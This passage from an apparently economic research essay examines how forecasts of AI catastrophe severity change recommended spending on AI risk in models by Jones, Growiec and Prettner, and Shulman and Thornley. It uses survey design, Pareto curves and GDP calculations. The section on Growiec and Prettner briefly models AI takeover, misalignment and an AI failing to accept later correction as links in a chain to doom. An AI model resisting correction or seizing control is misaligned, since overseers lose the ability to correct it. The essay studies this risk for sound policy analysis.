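| If it kills at least 50%, does it kill at least 90%? | 64% | 82% |
| If it kills at least 90%, do fewer than 5,000 people survive? | 92% | 23% |

Both columns multiply out to the same 18% extinction share, but their answers to the first and last questions differ greatly. Those questions also match what forecasters argued about in their written reasons. Someone who thinks remote communities would survive almost anything can lower only the last answer.

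Errors multiply in a chain of conditional questions. If a respondent overstated each of the five conditional probabilities by 50%, the implied probability of extinction would be 7.6 times too high. The survey should therefore show respondents the exceedance probabilities their answers imply and let them revise. It should also ask a random subset about extinction directly, to check whether the two methods agree.

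Half the respondents should answer in percentages and half as "1 in X". Both groups should see the same list of events with known probabilities, since the earlier experiment on the public changed the unit and the list together. I expect the unit to matter most for the first answer, which may be small, and least for the conditional ones. If so, the choice of unit makes only the height of the curve uncertain, and a modeller can trust the slope. If the conditional answers also change with the unit, the 18% extinction share is as unreliable as the probabilities it came from.

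The wording should be short, and the screen should repeat the cause, the deadline and the condition beside every answer box. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal argues that respondents probably misread one of LEAP's questions because it was long and complex and did not remind them what they were being asked. The LEAP team changed the wording but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. If respondents misread one step of a ladder, their probabilities for every step above it would also be wrong. The question should also specify how fast AI progresses, since the forecasts of LEAP's experts depended heavily on it.

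Researchers should then publish every respondent's answers, without names. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Published medians hide most of that disagreement. In the Delphi study, experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes, which is where a modeller most needs to see the disagreement. Medians of conditional answers would also be misleading, because multiplying them can give a curve that matches no respondent's beliefs.

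Pindyck's results show how much the order of fitting and averaging can matter. Fitting a Fréchet curve to each economist's answers and averaging the results gave a social cost of carbon of $203, while fitting one curve to all the answers gave $348. The order does not explain the whole gap, because the two calculations also used slightly different samples and discount rates. Nobody could separate these effects using only group results. With individual ladders, a modeller can average the probabilities at each death toll, as an expected-welfare calculation requires, and then check whether the result depends on a few respondents.

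## Putting the distribution into an economic model

A severity distribution changes an economic recommendation only if the economic model uses it. The model in Jones's 2025 paper is a good one to try because it represents risk as one number and the paper gives every value needed to solve the model. Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much of their income people should give up to make it safer.

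### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

One representative person has income y, spends x of it each year on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or the danger passes for good. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

where u is the utility of consumption, V is the value of the life that remains and β discounts it by 1% a year. At the best level of spending, the first-order condition holds:

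u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption today. The right side is the reduction in risk that the same dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects.

To get numbers, Jones needs a curve for what money can do. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which he sets at 1%, and φ is the largest fraction of that risk that spending could remove, which he sets at one half. The constant k measures how effectively spending reduces the removable risk. He chooses k so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If x is the share of GDP spent each year for ten years, k is 6.93.

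The value of life comes from American regulators, who put it at about $10 million. Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth some 180 years of consumption. That figure is for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live. Only 30 of those years remain when the risk arrives, so the model uses 135, and discounting brings it down to 122. With a risk-aversion coefficient θ of 2, the condition for the best x becomes

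e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 122 × (1 − x)²

The last factor accounts for each remaining dollar of consumption becoming more valuable as spending rises. At δ₀ = 1%, the solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk. The solution is 8.3% at δ₀ = 0.5% and 23.2% at δ₀ = 2%. Spending rises more slowly than the risk because each further dollar removes less of it.

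Setting x to zero in the equation shows that if δ₀ is below about 0.24%, even the first dollar spent costs more than it brings, so optimal spending is zero. (Jones's simplified condition puts this threshold at 0.33%.) He also ran ten million simulations, drawing δ₀ evenly from 0 to 2% and varying most of the other values. Optimal spending is zero in a third of them and averages 8.1% of GDP across all of them. The simulations vary the probability of extinction but keep the number of people who would die fixed.

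### The expected share killed as the risk term

The expected share of people killed can replace δ₀ here, just as it could replace the probability of extinction in Jones's earlier model. If a catastrophe kills people at random, this share is each person's total chance of dying in one, which is all that matters in the distribution to a self-interested person. The rest of the equation does not change.

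Jones's own argument supports this step. He motivates the model with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That figure was the share of people killed, not the probability of extinction.

The table gives solutions to his equation using the tournament superforecasters' forecasts for 2100, which are 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. For now, the calculation puts all of that risk in his ten-year period.

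| What counts as risk | Risk entered | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.38% | 5.3% |
| Lower limit for any curve | 0.56% | 9.5% |
| Pareto curve on share killed | 0.88% | 14.4% |
| Pareto curve on survivor ratio | 1.93% | 22.8% |
| Upper limit for any curve | 2.13% | 23.9% |

Leaving out partial catastrophes lowers the recommendation by at least 4 percentage points of GDP, whichever curve is right. The choice between the two Pareto curves changes it by a further 8 points. With the AI experts' forecasts, the recommendation is 27% of GDP for extinction only, 34% with the share curve and 40% with the survivor-ratio curve. The choice of curve matters proportionally less with these forecasts because spending has already removed so much of the removable risk.

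Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* raises ambiguity aversion, an unwillingness to rely on one probability when several are plausible. An ambiguity-averse planner prepares for the worst probability in a plausible set. If the set contains every curve that fits the two forecasts, every catastrophe is total under the worst one, and the planner spends 23.9%. That is only a percentage point more than the planner would spend under the survivor-ratio curve, so using that curve is close to assuming the worst.

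The substitution keeps the weak assumption that survivors live as well as they would have otherwise. It also assumes that spending lowers the probability of every death toll by the same proportion. If spending could instead remove up to half of the risk of partial catastrophe but none of the extinction risk, as better screening of DNA orders might, the best level of spending on the share curve would be 8.2% of GDP rather than 14.4%. A modeller who thinks that different programmes affect different parts of the distribution needs a separate risk term for each part.

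Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether society values extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and looks for evidence in spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to halve an annual risk to the country of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

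Her estimate shows why even a rough calculation needs care over severity. The 2.4 in a million combines the chance of an asteroid that could end civilisation with the chance that a smaller one, able to destroy a city, hits the United States. She counts both as the loss of the whole population. If the smaller one killed a million Americans, the implied value of a life would rise to about $1.2 million. That is still only a sixth of the benchmark, so it still supports her conclusion that governments have paid far less than the model's price for this kind of safety. She allows that the public may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may find such small probabilities hard to judge.

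### A forecast to 2100 in a ten-year model

The superforecasters' figures cover the 78 years from late 2022 to 2100, while the period in Jones's model lasts ten years. His period can't be extended to match, because the 40-year-old he models would have no life left to protect by the end of it. So the forecast has to be converted to ten years, most simply by spreading the risk evenly and taking one decade's share. The table compares the results as shares of GDP.

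| Forecasts used | Extinction only | Curve on share killed | Curve on survivor ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all the risk in one decade | 5.3% | 14.4% | 22.8% |
| Superforecasters, one decade's portion | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| AI experts, all the risk in one decade | 27.4% | 34.0% | 40.5% |
| AI experts, one decade's portion | 5.4% | 12.5% | 19.6% |

For the superforecasters, one decade's portion is 0.05% with extinction only, 0.11% on the share curve and 0.25% on the survivor-ratio curve. Only the last exceeds the 0.24% threshold, and barely. The same forecasts therefore support spending nothing or nearly a quarter of GDP, depending on the curve and on when the danger comes.

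The forecasters did not spread the risk evenly over time. Between their 2030 and 2050 deadlines, the survivor-ratio curve implies an average risk of 0.30% per decade, enough to justify spending 2.7% of GDP. After 2050, the risk falls to 0.26% per decade and the justified spending to 1.2% of GDP. The share curve stays below the threshold in both periods.

The choice of row depends on whether one believes the dangerous period has begun. Jones describes the period he models as a time of perils, which humanity passes through once. If it has begun, a one-decade share of a 2022 forecast is far too low, because the forecast averages over many futures in which powerful AI arrives late or never. The superforecasters who had to assume AGI by 2070 put extinction by 2100 at 1%, which is also Jones's baseline. If the dangerous decade lies at some unknown date, most of the forecast risk falls in other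 decades, and the one-decade share is closer to right. A planner might then also prefer to wait, since spending close to the danger can draw on what people have learned. Jones's model can't represent that choice because it has only one spending period.

### What the first dollars buy

A result of zero spending also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give a more hopeful estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, where they examine whether existing American rules for cost-benefit analysis would support a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their best guess is 0.5 points.

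At Jones's figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In his baseline model, that sum lowers the risk by 0.005 points, a twentieth of the lower estimate. Raising k twentyfold closes the gap. For a single decade's portion of the superforecasters' risk, the best spending becomes 1.0% of GDP with extinction only, 1.6% on the share curve and 2.2% on the survivor-ratio curve. All three now pass the threshold, and the choice of curve changes the best spending by a factor of about two.

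This comparison is rough. Most of the $400 billion would go to biosecurity, and Shulman and Thornley allot only about $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Their 0.1-point reduction in risk is also a judgement, which they defend by claiming that, across many worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Jones's value for k is no better founded. Cheap measures probably do more per dollar than the model implies, though, because its curve uses one constant for both the first billion and the last trillion.

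### A minimum death toll for every catastrophe

To handle partial catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they count every such event as killing exactly 5 billion out of 9 billion, or five-ninths of the population. For the probability, they combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into 17%. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% a decade. Multiplying by five-ninths gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

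The value of the package can be calculated from the same minimum death toll. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years. The package therefore passes the test even with deliberately unfavourable numbers. Counting deaths above the minimum would raise the value by at most a factor of 1.8, so the shape of the severity curve above the threshold has little effect on the result.

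On the superforecasters' share curve, AI has a 0.59% chance of killing at least five-ninths of humanity by 2100. On the survivor-ratio curve, the chance is 1.96%. Counting each such catastrophe as killing exactly five-ninths, and ignoring smaller ones, would miss more than three-fifths of the expected share killed by AI catastrophes on the share curve and more than two-fifths on the survivor-ratio curve. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their measures would also prevent smaller disasters, but leave out this benefit. They show that it could be large for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would alone be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

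The calculation also uses Ord's probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI and pandemics as if every such catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, five-ninths of the population. An existential catastrophe could kill fewer, and permanent disempowerment would qualify even if nobody died. The assumption therefore favors the package when fewer people would die, but it undercounts the deaths in a literal extinction.

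### Weight on future generations

In Jones's model, a self-interested person loses as much from their own death as from everyone's. Someone who also cares about future people loses more, mainly at the extinction point. To include this loss, Jones adds the welfare of people not yet born to V, assuming that there are as many of them as there are people today and that each life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The best spending then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. He describes this as equivalent to tripling V, but 29.5% follows only if future lives count as 360 years of consumption, without the reduction for the ten-year wait. That raises V from 135 years to 495, which is more than triple.

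A modeller using a severity distribution has to decide which catastrophes reduce the number of future people. If humanity recovers from anything short of extinction, the 360 years multiply only the probability of extinction. If a catastrophe that kills half of humanity also halves the number of descendants, the 360 years multiply the expected share of humanity killed. The table shows the best spending as a share of GDP under each assumption, using the superforecasters' forecasts and placing all the risk in one decade.

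| Curve | No weight on future people | Future people lost only in extinction | Future people lost in proportion to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 5.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Pareto on share killed | 14.4% | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Pareto on survivor ratio | 22.8% | 27.2% | 36.1% |

The choice of curve matters much less in the middle column, where the highest figure is 1.4 times the lowest, compared with more than four times for a self-interested person. The extinction share matters more. If the superforecasters' extinction forecast were five times too high, correcting it would lower the risk term on the share curve by 41% with no weight on future people, 62% with Jones's weight on them, and 77% with ten times as many future people. The result therefore depends more on the extinction forecast, the least reliable of the forecasts, as future people count for more.

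Refuges show most clearly how the two kinds of planner differ. A refuge that saved ten thousand people from an otherwise total catastrophe would prevent extinction but barely change the expected share of people killed. A self-interested person who did not expect a place inside would pay nothing for it. With Jones's weight on future people, and assuming full recovery afterwards, halving a 0.38% extinction risk with refuges would be worth about seven months of consumption to each person. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. They calculate that $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion.

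The weight people put on the extinction point seems to depend on what they are thinking about. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% among those prompted to consider the long term, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. A modeller basing this weight on public opinion would have to choose among those numbers, and that is a larger choice than which curve to use.

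### Calibrating a chain of events to one probability

Growiec and Prettner, in the April 2026 revision of their paper, model only one outcome, which they call doom. Since they know of no expert estimates for the four links in their chain, they choose values that reproduce published totals. For the superforecasters, these are 20% for the arrival of transformative AI and 10% each for takeover, misalignment from the start and later failure to accept correction. The resulting probability of doom is 0.38%, which matches the tournament's median for extinction by AI.

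The 0.38% total does not determine the four values. Certain arrival, a 10% chance of takeover and a 1.9% chance of failure at each of the last two links also produce it. But in their model the growth explosion comes only after a takeover by an AI that stays friendly, which has a probability of 1.6% on their values and 9.6% on the alternative ones. The two sets give the same probability of doom but differ sixfold on the chance of the benefit, and the decision their model is meant to inform depends on both. The match also treats two different events as the same, since their definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment, while the tournament's 0.38% covers only a fall in population below 5,000.

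The paper then computes the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept. With a 3% discount rate and 30% annual growth after takeover, the limit is 0.28% for a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5. (One sentence in the paper has 0.0028%, but its table and discussion give 0.28%.) The limit is 45% at a coefficient of 1 and about 0.001% at 2. Across most of that range of coefficients, no plausible severity curve would change the decision.

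Near the 0.28% limit, the choice between extinction risk and expected share killed can change the model's result. The tournament's best-scoring superforecasters put extinction by AI at 0.088%, below the limit, while their two forecasts on the share curve give an expected share killed of 0.48%, above it. Used as the risk at takeover, the extinction figure implies going ahead and the expected share killed implies stopping. Both figures are too low for that purpose because they include futures in which no takeover happens.

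Even this substitution requires a choice about welfare. In the reading that Growiec and Prettner call Millian, the planner cares about the welfare of the average living person, not the number of people. If the survivors' consumption did not change, a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would then leave welfare unchanged, and only extinction would lower it. In the reading they call Benthamite, the planner also cares about the number of people, so permanently losing a share s of humanity lowers welfare by the same share. Their numerical results apply to either reading, because switching between them changes only the discount rate. A model with partial catastrophes has to use the Benthamite reading or something close to it.

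They also calculate what people would pay to eliminate the risk. With a coefficient of 1, the same discount rate and the same growth, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year forever. In that case, the formula for the share of consumption people would pay is 1 − e^(−20.8p), where p is the risk. For the superforecasters' figures, it gives 7.6% if p counts only extinction, 16.6% if p is the expected share killed from the share curve, and 32.9% if p is the expected share killed from the survivor-ratio curve. These percentages are the most people would pay for complete and certain safety, whereas Jones's are recommended budgets for a partial reduction over ten years.

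### Catastrophes as lost consumption

Treating deaths from an AI catastrophe as lost consumption can give an infinite result. Economists who study financial disasters usually measure them as lost consumption, and Barro and Jin did so for wars and depressions, using the Pareto curve on 1/(1 − b) described earlier. Applying this to AI would mean treating the death of 90% of humanity as a 90% fall in everyone's consumption.

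Under constant relative risk aversion with θ above 1, a person whose consumption falls by a factor R loses utility in proportion to R^(θ−1) − 1. If R follows a Pareto curve with tail index α, the average of R^(θ−1) is finite only when α is greater than θ − 1. Marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, rises with R^θ, so its average is finite only when α is greater than θ. If that average is infinite, a person would give up almost anything today to have one more dollar in the worst outcomes. With θ = 2, α must exceed 1 for the first average to be finite and 2 for the second. The fitted survivor-ratio indices for AI are far below both limits, at about 0.12 for the superforecasters and 0.10 for the AI experts. Barro and Jin's index for consumption disasters is 6.27, so both averages are finite for any θ below 6.27.

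The economist Martin Weitzman called this kind of result a dismal theorem in his work on climate change. If the tail is fat enough, the value of avoiding disaster is unlimited, however unlikely the disaster is. In practice modellers avoid this by cutting the distribution off at some largest loss, but the choice of cut-off then determines the result. The table shows this for the superforecasters' survivor-ratio curve with θ = 2, with all the probability beyond the cut-off placed at the cut-off. The last column is the expected loss for each year that the fall in consumption lasts.

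| Largest fall in consumption allowed | Factor by which consumption falls | Expected loss, in years of present consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 7 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.4 |
| 99.99% | 8,000 | 66 |
| Matching 5,000 survivors of 8 billion | 1.6 million | 6,900 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, yet the expected loss rises more than sixty-thousandfold. Evidence about AI does not help choose between the rows, because the choice depends on how people value lives of extreme poverty. Switching to the share curve would not help, because it also places 0.38% on extinction. If extinction counts as zero consumption, any positive probability of it makes the expected loss infinite once θ is 1 or more.

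The value of life gives a reason to stop at the first row. In *The AI Dilemma*, a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. With θ = 2, that implies that utility falls to zero, the value the model assigns to being dead, when consumption drops to a seventh of its present level. The model would treat anyone poorer than that as worse off than dead, so it should not include losses greater than death. Multiplying the expected share killed, 1.93%, by six gives 0.12 years, close to the 0.11 in the first row. A modeller who counts the victims as dead, at the ordinary value of a life, therefore gets nearly the same answer without choosing a cut-off.
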